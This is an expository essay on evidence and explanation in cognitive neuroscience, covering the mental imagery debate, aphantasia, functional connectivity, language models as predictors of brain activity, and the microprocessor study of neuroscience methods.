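Now suppose both experiments use the same pair of tasks, and there is a 10% chance that the tasks differ in some way besides borrowing. If they do, both methods give a positive result whatever the region does. Each method still has the same 80% and 20% rates overall, which means that when the tasks are sound, the rates must be 7/9 and 1/9. The chance that both results are positive is then

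- if the region does the borrowing: 0.1 + 0.9 × (7/9)² ≈ 0.644
- if it doesn't: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111

The combined ratio is 5.8 instead of 16, and confidence rises only to 85%. A third method that uses the same tasks makes things slightly worse.

| Positive results | Ratio if errors are independent | Ratio if methods share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |

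The ratio falls because sound methods miss a real effect fairly often, so an unbroken run of positive results increasingly suggests that the methods share a fault.

Methods can also be linked by their history. In *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the philosopher William Bechtel points out that researchers usually adopt a new technique before anyone understands how it works. A century after Camillo Golgi introduced his silver stain, nobody knew why it coloured only a few of the neurons in a sample, the property that made it useful. Researchers therefore judge a technique largely by whether its results form a clear and repeatable pattern, agree with those of other techniques, and fit a plausible theory. They often adjust a new technique until it reproduces an older one's results.

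This calibration limits what the agreement can show. If you mark the freezing and boiling points on a new thermometer by copying an old one, the two will agree at those points even if the old one is wrong. Agreement at 60 degrees is more informative. But new techniques attract the most interest where older ones have produced no results for comparison. In 1994, for example, Endel Tulving and his colleagues used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer, and concluded that the left frontal lobe is more involved in storing memories of events and the right in retrieving them. Other teams could repeat the results, but there was little evidence that damage to those areas impaired either process. When later studies used unfamiliar faces instead of words, storing them activated the right side. Bechtel thought it was too early to say whether Tulving's pattern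 was real.

### Pictures or sentences?

The dispute over mental images is a good test of converging evidence, because researchers have applied almost every available method to it since Anderson showed how to build a sentence-like model that mimics a picture-like one.

Stephen Kosslyn (2005), in *Mental Images and the Brain*, argues that mental images depict objects. A representation depicts an object if each part of it corresponds to a part of the object, and distances between its parts roughly reflect distances between the object's parts. Many visual areas of the cortex are laid out like this, so that neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points in the tissue. Kosslyn calls these areas together the "visual buffer". On his theory, memory stores shapes in a compressed code. To judge whether a donkey's ears are longer than an ear of corn, the brain unpacks the code into a pattern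 in the buffer, and attention then selects part of the pattern for closer processing.

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, defends what he calls the null hypothesis, that thinking with images uses the same kind of representation as other thinking, probably something like sentences in an inner language, and differs only in its subject matter, which includes how things look. He explains many of the experiments by **tacit knowledge**, which people can use without necessarily being able to state it. When someone asks them to imagine a scene, they use this knowledge to simulate what would happen if they were looking at it. Pylyshyn admits that "in my heart of hearts" he doubts that imagery is just like other reasoning, but he complains that nobody has properly said what the difference is.

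### Scanning and rotating images

In a 1978 experiment, Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map, picture it, and focus on one place, such as the church. When they heard the name of another place, they pressed a button as soon as they could "see" it on their imagined map. They took longer when the place was farther away. People also take longer to mentally rotate something through a larger angle, as with Anderson's tilted letters. These results exclude a simple sentence-like theory in which people look up a stored fact about the named place, because that should take equally long wherever they start.

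Pylyshyn's version has not been ruled out. People know that their eyes take longer to travel farther across a real map, so they may imagine it that way. If so, a different task should produce different times. He and Liam Bannon asked people to imagine a map on which one light went off and another came on at the same moment. The time they took to "see" the new light did not depend on the distance between the two. Distance also made no difference in another experiment, in which people focused on one place, moved to a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first.

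This rules out a picture theory in which attention must always cross the space between two points in an image. A picture theory in which attention can jump is still possible, but then having a picture doesn't mean that attention must take longer to move between points that are farther apart, so the 1978 result is much weaker evidence for that theory.

Peter Slezak found a problem for another version of the picture theory of mental imagery. He asked people to memorise unfamiliar shapes that look like something else when turned by 90 degrees. Nobody could recognise the new figure by turning the image in their mind, but they could when they drew the shape from memory and turned the paper. People therefore can't inspect a mental image exactly as they would a drawing, though a supporter of the theory could say that the inner picture is too faint or unstable to inspect in this way.

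Pylyshyn accepts that tacit knowledge doesn't explain everything either. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that it isn't a complete explanation of imagery, "if it is an explanation at all", and that knowledge about the brain is crucial for settling the debate.

### Activity in early visual cortex

In 1995 Kosslyn's team used PET to scan people as they imagined line drawings they had memorised. Their eyes were closed, and they imagined each drawing at the size of a square that covered 0.25, 4 or 16 degrees of their view. The small images activated the part of the primary visual cortex (Area 17, or V1) that responds to small things at the centre of the view, and the larger images activated the parts that respond to larger things. If the result holds up, it rules out any theory in which imagery never involves this area.

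Other teams had found no such activity. Kosslyn noticed that they had compared imagery with lying in the dark, in one case while trying to "visualize blackness", so his team's 1995 experiment compared imagery with both rest and a listening task. The activity appeared only in the comparison with listening, because the primary visual cortex was more active at rest than during listening. But the choice of comparison didn't explain every negative result. In 1996 Emmanuel Mellet and colleagues also used a listening task for comparison and still found no activity there when people imagined figures made of blocks.

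Kosslyn and William Thompson reviewed more than 50 studies in 2003. They concluded that early visual cortex tends to be active when a task requires fine details of shape and the scanner is sensitive enough, but not when the task is about spatial layout. They therefore gave up the claim that all visual imagery uses pictures in early visual cortex, but kept the claim that some does. Because they drew these conditions from the same studies the conditions were meant to explain, fitting those studies gave the revised theory little support until it could also predict new results.

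Pylyshyn argues that even the positive results don't support the view that mental images are like pictures. Kosslyn's team showed that large images activated a different part of the cortex from small ones, but not that they activated a larger part. The usual explanation of why people find details faster in large images requires a larger active area, because it assumes that people are inspecting a larger display. Pylyshyn adds that the location of a representation doesn't reveal its format. A computer can store a photograph in a file whose physical layout looks nothing like the photograph.

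The sentence-like theory is therefore still consistent with the scans if it allows some of its sentences to be in visual cortex. Unlike the picture theory, however, it gave no reason to expect that the active part of visual cortex would change with the size of the image. The scans therefore favour the picture theory somewhat but do not rule out the sentence-like theory.

### Magnetic pulses and missing tissue

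In *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery* (1999), Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues tested whether activity in the primary visual cortex contributes to visual imagery. PET scans showed activity there while people with closed eyes compared imagined sets of stripes, for instance by length. In a separate experiment, the team applied repeated magnetic pulses to the back of the head before the same task. People then did worse than after sham stimulation, both when they imagined the stripes and when they looked at real ones. This is strong evidence against the theory that activity in early visual cortex is only a by-product of imagery, a possibility the scans alone could not rule out.

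Blood flow can't explain the effect of the pulses, so the two methods are partly independent. But both used the stripes task, and if people compared the stripes without using imagery, both results would be misleading about imagery. The pulses may also have acted through connected areas. Bestmann and Feredoes cite evidence that stimulating V5, an area that responds to motion, can change how excitable the primary visual cortex is, and an effect from the primary visual cortex to V5 is also plausible. Wherever the pulses acted, the result is compatible with a theory that imagery uses sentence-like representations, because the pulses could have disrupted the representations of the stripes.

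In 1992 Martha Farah and colleagues reported testing a woman before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, which contain the early visual areas. After the operation, the largest image she could form was about half as wide as before but just as tall. A picture theory predicts this, because each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the view. Pylyshyn replied that she'd had nearly a year to get used to her narrower view, and may have simulated what she now saw. If he is right, she should have imagined things at their old width until she learned how the world now looked to her. Testing her soon after the operation might have shown whether she did.

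Pylyshyn cites several reports of other patients who lost their sight through damage to visual cortex but can still form visual images. These cases rule out the theory that every visual image requires an intact primary visual cortex. Kosslyn's theory can still be true, because some tissue may remain and because the visual buffer includes other areas with a map-like layout. Studies of monkeys and other primates suggest that about half of all visual areas have such a layout. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any spared area could hold the picture.

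Evidence from brain damage also supports the idea that there is more than one kind of imagery. In 1985 David Levine, Joshua Warach and Farah described a patient with parietal damage who could visualise objects but not directions, and another with temporal damage who had the opposite problem. Both cases would be hard to explain with a single system for all images. Kosslyn's revised theory predicts such differences, and Pylyshyn's is compatible with them if knowledge of shapes and knowledge of directions depend on different regions.

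### People without imagery

Some healthy people have little or no voluntary imagery, a condition called **aphantasia**. *Beyond self-report* reports that about 4% of people say they have no conscious imagery. *Missing images* reports that the pupils of people with aphantasia contract less in response to imagined things, and that imagining something has less influence on what they perceive next. These findings are evidence against the explanation that they simply describe ordinary experiences differently.

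People can't ordinarily shrink their pupils at will, so it is hard to see how they could produce the pupil effect just by acting out what they know about seeing, as Pylyshyn proposes. People with aphantasia can think about how something looks without having an image, which is a problem for the simplest version of the null hypothesis, in which the two are the same. A theory in which images are sentence-like thoughts could still be right if it added a special connection between some of those thoughts and the visual system.

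Aphantasia is also a problem for picture theories. *Beyond self-report* finds very little evidence that people with aphantasia have cognitive deficits, although *Missing images* describes studies in which they recalled fewer details of their own past. If people with aphantasia can do most imagery tasks, those tasks don't require a conscious picture. They may use unconscious pictures or reason in words instead.

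*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports an experiment by Cabbai and colleagues that makes the unconscious option more plausible. When people with aphantasia heard sounds such as a cat's meow, their primary visual cortex contained decodable information about the sounds' content, even though they experienced no image. When they deliberately tried to form an image, decoding was no better than chance. This rules out the theory that decodable information in that area is enough for a conscious image.

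It doesn't settle what format the information has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* criticizes the assumption, which people often make unknowingly, that anyone who has imagery must have inner pictures. Researchers also disagree about whether early visual cortex is the right place to look. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* cites one team that links the excitability of this cortex to the strength of people's imagery, and another that considers the left fusiform gyrus more important. It also cites Nadine Dijkstra's conclusion that imagery can use early visual cortex but doesn't always do so, which is close to the position Kosslyn had reached twenty years earlier.

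### Constraints from other sciences

A theory of cognition can also conflict with what biologists already know about the brain. Köhler proposed that perception depends on electrical fields in the cortex, but cats could still see shapes with mica in their visual cortex, which should have disrupted those fields. Biological facts usually come from research unrelated to the theory, which makes a shared error less likely.

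Anatomy rules out the theory that an image of a solid object is a scale model in visual cortex. The map in the primary visual cortex is flat. Pylyshyn points out that going deeper into the tissue doesn't lead to points farther away in the scene, yet people rotate imagined objects in depth much as they do in the plane of a page. If the cortex does contain a picture, it must represent depth by some other code. Anatomy has also helped Kosslyn by revealing a route through which memories could produce images in the primary visual cortex. In macaques, nearly every forward connection between visual areas has a backward one of similar size, and some connections run directly to the primary visual cortex from an area for recognising objects.

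**Neural timing** rules out some theories of recognition. A neuron needs several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a familiar face in less than half a second. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row in such tasks. If we compared a face with each of 5,000 known faces in turn, at 5 milliseconds per comparison, recognition could take 25 seconds. A theory in which the brain makes many comparisons at once avoids this problem.

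Evidence from **development** counts heavily against the theory that people must learn spatial thinking through sight. Pylyshyn cites many studies in which blind people showed nearly all the usual imagery effects, including effects on response times. Blind children also start using words for spatial relations spontaneously, as sighted children do. These findings rule out a picture theory in which the medium for scanning and rotating images has to come from visual experience, but not a spatial medium that can also develop through touch and movement.

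Evidence from comparative biology makes untenable the idea that a single pathway handles both what an object is and where it is. Studies of brain damage in monkeys had shown that a pathway into the temporal lobe is important for identifying objects and one into the parietal lobe for locating them. In 1991 James Haxby and colleagues used PET to find a similar division in people. Bechtel considers this a good case of convergence, but notes that researchers sometimes identify the human counterpart of a monkey area by looking for one that responds to the same stimuli. Where they have done that, some of the agreement between species results from how the areas were matched.

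### Uttal's objection and the theories nobody has thought of

Uttal was not persuaded by appeals to converging methods. He thought he had already shown that the problem was intractable, and he didn't think combining methods could solve an intractable problem.

Converging evidence can't help us choose between two theories when each result is equally likely under both. Each result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying these ratios together still gives 1. For example, if no method can distinguish a mental picture from a sentence-like representation that mimics it, using a hundred methods is no better than using one.

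Researchers can eliminate theories by testing a finite set of serious rivals, not every possible mechanism. If there were 16 serious rivals and each experiment excluded half of those that remained, four experiments would leave one. Real experiments are rarely so decisive. After decades of work on imagery, theories that mental images are like pictures and theories that they are like sentences both survive, because their supporters have revised them. But supporters of picture theories can no longer claim that every image appears in early visual cortex, and supporters of sentence theories can no longer treat activity there as irrelevant. The evidence has therefore eliminated specific theories of both kinds, though it hasn't settled which kind is right.

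Researchers can't eliminate theories that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. Suppose a researcher gives theories A and B a probability of 45% each and leaves 10% for an unknown theory. Two independent results then together favour A over B by 16 to 1. If the unknown theory would have predicted those results as well as A did, the probabilities become 78% for A, 5% for B and 17% for the unknown theory. The evidence against B has made the unknown theory more probable too. Researchers can't do this calculation in practice, because they don't know what an unknown theory predicts.

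The original options in the imagery debate were pictures and sentences. In Kosslyn's current theory, shapes are stored in a third format, a compressed code that records the presence or absence of many attributes. He says these attributes have no simple interpretation of their own.

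## When does a model of brain activity explain, and not only predict?

Researchers can now predict part of a person's brain activity during a story from the internal activity of a language model, an artificial neural network trained on text. Like the contents of Kosslyn's compressed code, most of the numbers they use are hard to interpret. Good predictions don't make such a model an explanation. The neuroscientist Sander van Bree gives the example of a speedometer in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2023). The pointer accurately shows a car's speed but doesn't help move the car.

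### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers disagree about what a model must contain to explain something. Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend a **mechanistic account**, in which a model explains only if its variables correspond to real parts of the system and their activities, and the relations between the variables correspond to the ways those parts affect one another. The harbour master's tide formula does not meet these conditions.

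On James Woodward's **interventionist account**, a model explains something only if we can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. A rule that relates the temperature of a gas in a sealed tank to its pressure can explain the pressure without describing molecules, because it predicts what heating the tank would do.

Robert Cummins thought that psychologists mainly explain capacities, such as the ability to subtract, by **functional analysis**. They break a capacity into simpler ones and show how using these in the right order amounts to using the original capacity. The steps in Dehaene's model of arithmetic are an analysis of this kind, wherever in the brain they happen. Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini have replied that a functional analysis is an unfinished mechanistic explanation, which does not yet identify the parts.

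The vision scientist David Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out, such as the difference between two numbers, and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as borrowing or counting down. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

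Kanwisher's finding that the fusiform face area responds more strongly to faces than to objects leaves something out on all four accounts.

| Account | What the scans supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | A place where some of the parts may be | Which cells or circuits do the work, and how they affect one another |
| Interventionist | What happens to the region if the picture changes | What happens to recognition if the region's activity changes |
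| Functional analysis | A hint that seeing faces involves some operation that seeing objects uses less | The simpler operations that together amount to recognising a face |
| Marr's levels | A candidate site for the implementation | What the region computes, and by what steps |

Later, electrical stimulation of the area changed how faces looked to patients. This provided part of the evidence that the interventionist account requires, but none of the steps that the mechanistic account requires. The two accounts can also differ on whether a finished model explains. A formula that correctly gave a person's chance of recognising a face at every level of activity in the region would be an explanation for Woodward, but not for Craver and Kaplan. Uttal thought that only theories based on neurons could explain the mind, so his complaint that imaging merely describes is most convincing on the mechanistic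 account.

### A stage before mechanism

Van Bree combines Marr's levels with the mechanistic account. In his view, an algorithm and the parts of the brain that carry it out together explain a computation. He places most of cognitive neuroscience in a "premechanism" stage, which narrows down where and when to look for the mechanism.

Suppose scans link four brain regions to the sounds of words, word recognition, grammar and meaning, respectively. Stimulation then shows that disrupting each region impairs its own process, and recordings show the order in which the regions become active. Researchers would have what van Bree calls a causal pathway, but they still couldn't say how the neurons in any region produce the response to "dog" rather than the response to "cat". On van Bree's view, research can remain in the premechanism stage even after a successful intervention.

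Van Bree doesn't think researchers should wait for a complete map before they propose mechanisms. His example of a model that has reached the mechanism stage comes from Mark Mazurek and colleagues, who in 2003 tied the adding up of evidence about moving dots to particular neurons. Some neurons in a motion area called MT fire faster for rightward motion and others for leftward motion. According to the model, neurons in LIP add up the difference over time. In simplified form,

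E(t) = ∫ (R − L) dt

where R and L are the firing rates of the two groups in MT, and the monkey chooses right when E reaches a threshold, or left when it reaches the same value below zero. Take invented rates of 30 spikes per second for R and 20 for L, with a threshold of 5. Ignoring noise, the monkey chooses right after half a second. If someone stimulates the leftward neurons until they fire at 25, the choice should take a full second, and at 40 the monkey should choose left. The model therefore answers "what if" questions about particular cells.

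The evidence is stronger for the model's MT half than for its LIP half. In 1990 Daniel Salzman and colleagues stimulated direction-selective neurons in MT and biased monkeys' choices towards the direction those neurons preferred. For LIP, van Bree relies on the match between the neurons' activity and the model, the kind of resemblance Teller distrusted, and Katz's team found that silencing LIP hardly affected the monkeys' choices. Van Bree's own test is whether researchers can alter the outcome by intervening on the parts. By that test, the model may describe the right algorithm but assign half of it to the wrong brain area.

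*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* acknowledges that its proposal inherits any flaws in Marr's levels, and that different algorithms and parts might produce the same computation. A theory that reaches the mechanism stage is therefore explanatory, but not yet necessary.

### Can correlations between regions explain anything?

The dispute over functional connectivity, the correlation between different regions' activity, turns on the same accounts. Researchers represent the brain as a network, with regions as nodes and correlations as the lines, or edges, between them. Craver denies that these networks explain brain function, because "the nodes aren't working parts, and the edges are only correlations". Kostić and Khalifa, in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, call this the Wrong Stuff Objection and set it out as an argument:

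1. Functional connectivity models represent only correlations between regions whose boundaries are a matter of convention.
2. Models that represent only such correlations don't explain anything.
3. So functional connectivity models don't explain anything.

The regions are set by convention, because researchers impose the voxel grid on the brain and place scalp electrodes at standard distances around the head.

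Kostić and Khalifa accept the second step for the sake of argument and reject the first. They say critics interpret the network too narrowly, by giving meaning only to its nodes and edges and then looking for the explanation in the edges. A diagram of real nerve connections would not count as explanatory by that standard either. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz described the nervous system of a tiny worm as a "small-world" network, in which neighbouring neurons tend to connect to one another but a few long-range shortcuts keep all paths short. This structure helps explain how signals spread quickly through the worm, since they would take longer without the shortcuts. The explanation comes from the shape of the whole network rather than from any single synapse.

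Their main example from functional connectivity concerns epilepsy. In 2019 Robert Helling and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of patients who were starting or gradually stopping a drug. They measured how likely a pattern in one channel was to coincide with a pattern in another, then averaged over all pairs of channels:

mean connectivity = (sum of sᵢⱼ over all pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2]

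Here sᵢⱼ is the synchronisation between channels i and j, and n is the number of channels. With 20 channels, there would be 190 pairs. The average fell in patients who responded well and rose in those who responded badly. Kostić and Khalifa interpret a high average as too much synchrony across the brain, which makes seizures more likely. On this interpretation, it doesn't matter that the electrodes' positions are set by convention, because synchrony is a property of the whole brain. In a simulation with 128 generic units, the link between synchrony and seizures held whether connection strength or a property of the tissue caused the change.

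Woodward objects that synchrony is an effect of the neurons' activity and wiring, so it can't explain that activity. Kostić and Khalifa answer that synchrony could still explain the seizures. This is a good reply, since an effect of one thing can cause something else.

Kostić and Khalifa are less convincing when they present the drug as an intervention on synchrony. On Woodward's account, an intervention tests whether synchrony causes seizures only if it doesn't also affect seizures by another route. A drug that makes neurons less excitable might reduce synchrony and separately prevent seizures. Lower excitability would then be a common cause of both, which is the same fork as in the subtraction experiment. Kostić and Khalifa have shown that a functional connectivity model can state an explanation as well as describe, but the patients' recordings don't establish whether this explanation is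 true. Methods that estimate the direction of influence between regions might help, but they also rely on risky assumptions.

Bassett and Bertolero reach a sensible compromise by separating an explanation from the evidence for it. They regard a network statistic by itself as descriptive. But one could theorize that "connector hubs", regions with links to many different groups of regions, coordinate those groups. People with strong connector hubs have more distinct groups and do better on cognitive tests. Damage to the hubs makes the groups less distinct and causes widespread deficits. The correlations are then evidence for the theory, even though no correlation in the network represents the coordination.

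### Predicting brain responses from a language model

Language models provide the hardest current case, because their predictions can be good while nobody agrees on what they explain. To make the predictions, researchers give a model the same text that volunteers read or hear in the scanner. They record the activity of one layer of the model for each word, combine the values for all the words that belong to one scan, and fit a linear equation for each voxel:

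predicted signal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The x's are the model's internal values and the w's are weights. GPT2-XL, a model from 2019 that features in much of this research, has 1,600 values per layer, while a typical experiment may include only a few hundred sentences. With so many weights, the equation could fit the noise perfectly, so researchers usually choose weights that minimise

Σ(actual − predicted)² + λΣw²

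where the second term penalises large weights. They then test the equation on brain data that they left out of the fitting.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used this approach, though without the penalty, to compare 43 models on three sets of recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) calls their study the most cited of its kind. GPT2-XL did best, and on one set it accounted for all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the data. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. Untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well too. Schrimpf's team took the results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language, and that the design of these models might itself make them more brain-like.

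*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, from 2022, explains why this would be a large change for the field. Older theories of language combine categories such as nouns and verbs by explicit rules, whereas language models learn from examples, with little or no built-in knowledge of grammar. In Cummins's terms, the older theories offered a functional analysis that people could read, but the language models that replaced them in these experiments don't.

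### A baseline without any words

The most serious flaw in the 2021 study was how it divided the data between fitting and testing. In one set of recordings, people read short passages one sentence at a time. Schrimpf's team assigned sentences to fitting or testing at random, so the test might include the second sentence of a passage while the first and third were in the fitting data. Brain signals change gradually, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so neighbouring sentences have similar signals, and a model can do well on the test just by giving them similar predictions.

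Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a baseline that does only this. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that resembles the lists for nearby sentences in the same passage and has nothing in common with the lists for other passages. It contains no information about words, yet it predicted the brain data better than GPT2-XL did. When the team put each passage entirely in either the training data or the test data, the baseline's advantage disappeared, because it can't predict anything about a passage it wasn't trained on.

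Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to all three sets of recordings. They also tested simpler explanations that survive the corrected split, such as a word's or sentence's position and the number of words in each stretch of time. To measure the overlap with a language model (LM), they calculated

overlap = 1 − (R²both − R²simple) / R²LM

where R² is the share of variation that a model predicts. If GPT2-XL predicts 10% by itself, the simple features 9%, and both together 10.5%, the overlap is 85%.

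| Recordings | Random split: overlap with the wordless baseline | Corrected split: overlap with simple features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people reading passages (fMRI) | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| 5 people reading sentences (electrodes) | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| 5 people listening to stories (fMRI) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For the passages, the simple features included a list of numbers for each word that is the same in every context. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved the predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels for the passages and in none of the regions for the stories.

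Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted. The 2024 paper explains that a network with random weights can carry this information because each word adds a small positive amount to some of the network's values, so the total for a sentence reflects its length. This result leaves little reason to think that the network's design makes it brain-like, at least on these recordings.

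With the corrected split, the link between predicting the next word and predicting brain activity was significant only when the comparison included models that ignore context, which do badly at both tasks. Among the 34 models that use context, those that predicted words better no longer tended to predict brain activity better.

But a large overlap doesn't show that the brain activity has nothing to do with language. Hadidi and colleagues point out that in recordings of people reading sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as a person builds up the meaning. A word's position in the sentence predicts that rise, and so would a correct theory of how people build meaning. These data can't separate the two, so they are poor evidence for or against the language model.

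### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who reviewed an early version of Hadidi's paper in *Open reviews* (2025), accepted that the flaw was real but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. Many research groups had kept neighbouring data together. He also noted that Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found the link with next-word prediction in much larger samples, with fMRI data from 100 people and MEG data from 95. The published version of the paper limits its conclusions to Schrimpf's three sets of recordings. It also reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found that only one had split the data at random. It describes the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

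Later results are mixed. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between language models and brain activity remained after reducing the number of values per model and changing the measure of similarity. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter criteria and found that none of the tested models' representations met them, because control variables explained the apparent successes. Jia's paper is a single-author preprint based on already processed data, so it shouldn't carry much weight yet.

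The results also depend on whether researchers use a language model's word probabilities or its internal activity. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that surprisal from larger models predicts brain activity less well, even though larger models are generally better at predicting words. But in 2024 Zhuoqiao Hong and colleagues compared models' internal activity with brain recordings and found that larger models matched the recordings better.

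Even where the link with next-word prediction holds, it has more than one possible explanation. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) suggest that learning to predict words makes a model pick up features of language that are useful for many purposes. The brain may use some of the same features without constantly predicting the next word. On present evidence, language models probably capture something about brain responses beyond timing and position, at least in the larger recordings, but the reason is unsettled.

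### From a good fit to a shared mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the logic of moving from a good fit to a claim about how the brain works. Let M mean that the model and the brain share a mechanism, and P that the model predicts brain activity. The argument is then

- M → P: if they share a mechanism, the model will predict brain activity.
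- P: the model predicts brain activity.
- Therefore M: they share a mechanism.

This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch can agree to the second without sharing a mechanism. According to a University of Basel abstract (2021) for a talk on the same work, the argument can at first look like modus ponens, a valid form of inference. It would be valid if the first line were P → M, meaning that any model which predicts brain activity shares the brain's mechanism. But that claim is what needs to be shown, and the wordless baseline is a counterexample to it.

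The same mistake can support a claim about what the brain *doesn't* do. Nai Ding and colleagues had people listen to four words a second, arranged so that every two words formed a phrase and every four a sentence. Brain activity followed all three rhythms, at 4, 2 and 1 cycles per second, which looked like evidence that the brain builds phrases and sentences. Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang then produced the same three rhythms from lists of numbers representing individual words, with no representation of a sentence. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* criticises people who concluded from this that the brain doesn't represent sentences, a conclusion Frank and Yang hadn't drawn. Their result shows that a mechanism without sentence representations is sufficient to produce the rhythms.

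As with reverse inference, a good fit can still make it more likely that the model and the brain share a mechanism. But the fit is weak evidence if 90% of models without that mechanism would pass the same test, so researchers need baselines and controls to find out how easy the test is to pass.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* describes a harder test for models of vision. A model that matches one visual area should also resemble each of the other areas as closely as that area does. These patterns of similarity between areas are very stable across people, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them, and models with nearly equal scores on the usual test differ sharply on this one. Such a failure is informative because, if a correct model would reproduce the patterns, a model that doesn't is incorrect, as long as the measurements and other assumptions are sound.

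Other researchers have altered the language model itself. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports training models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting words in the same text. The models became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. At most, this shows that the training removed something necessary for the *model's* competence. Any system that handles language may need information about meaning and grammar, and that information may help predict brain activity regardless of how the brain uses it.

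To turn a language model into a functional analysis of how people understand language, researchers would first have to know which of its features produce its fit to brain activity. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) begins to address this by translating a model's activity into features that are easier to interpret. The best set of features predicted brain responses to whole stories left out of the fitting nearly as well as the model's original activity did, and a small number of features recurred across language regions. Identifying these features still doesn't explain what the brain does with them.

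The mechanistic account is even harder to establish, because nobody has shown that the layers of GPT2-XL correspond to parts of the brain. GPT2-XL is a transformer, a type of network that can directly access hundreds of earlier words, which a person listening to a story can't do.

On Woodward's account, a language model can already explain a little. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a model based on GPT2-XL to choose new sentences predicted to produce especially strong or weak responses in the brain's language regions. The predictions held up in people whose data the team hadn't used to build the model. Researchers could therefore use the model to predict how the responses would change if the sentence were different, but not how they would change if some of the neurons in those regions stopped firing.

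## What do these limits mean for interpreting artificial neural networks?

Researchers can switch off any unit they choose in GPT2-XL, which they can't do with neurons in a healthy volunteer's language regions. Artificial networks therefore help show which problems in brain research would remain even with perfect access to the brain. A computer chip allows a stricter test of the research methods, because engineers already know how it works.

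### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this wiring, which let them record every transistor at every moment. The chip's "behaviours" were the first ten seconds of starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

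Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers from its registers (small stores for data) to a circuit that adds them. That circuit is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this account the usual analyses would recover.

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed |
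|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that aren't specific to any game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | Some that were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
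| Averaging the activity in each area | Rhythms that differed between areas, as in the brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between areas | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results (true) | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

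Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors made all three games fail, while disabling any one of another 1,565 affected none of them. A further 186 each mattered to only one game, but Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude from such a result that there is, for example, a Donkey Kong transistor.

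### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a processor and the brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from moment to moment, have spare circuits that can compensate for damage, and change as they learn. A small team designed the chip, while the brain evolved. A processor can also run any number of programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware".

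Jonas and Kording agree that the chip and the brain are very different, but reply that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of part, no randomness and far fewer modules. They see little reason to expect a method that fails on the chip to do better on the brain.

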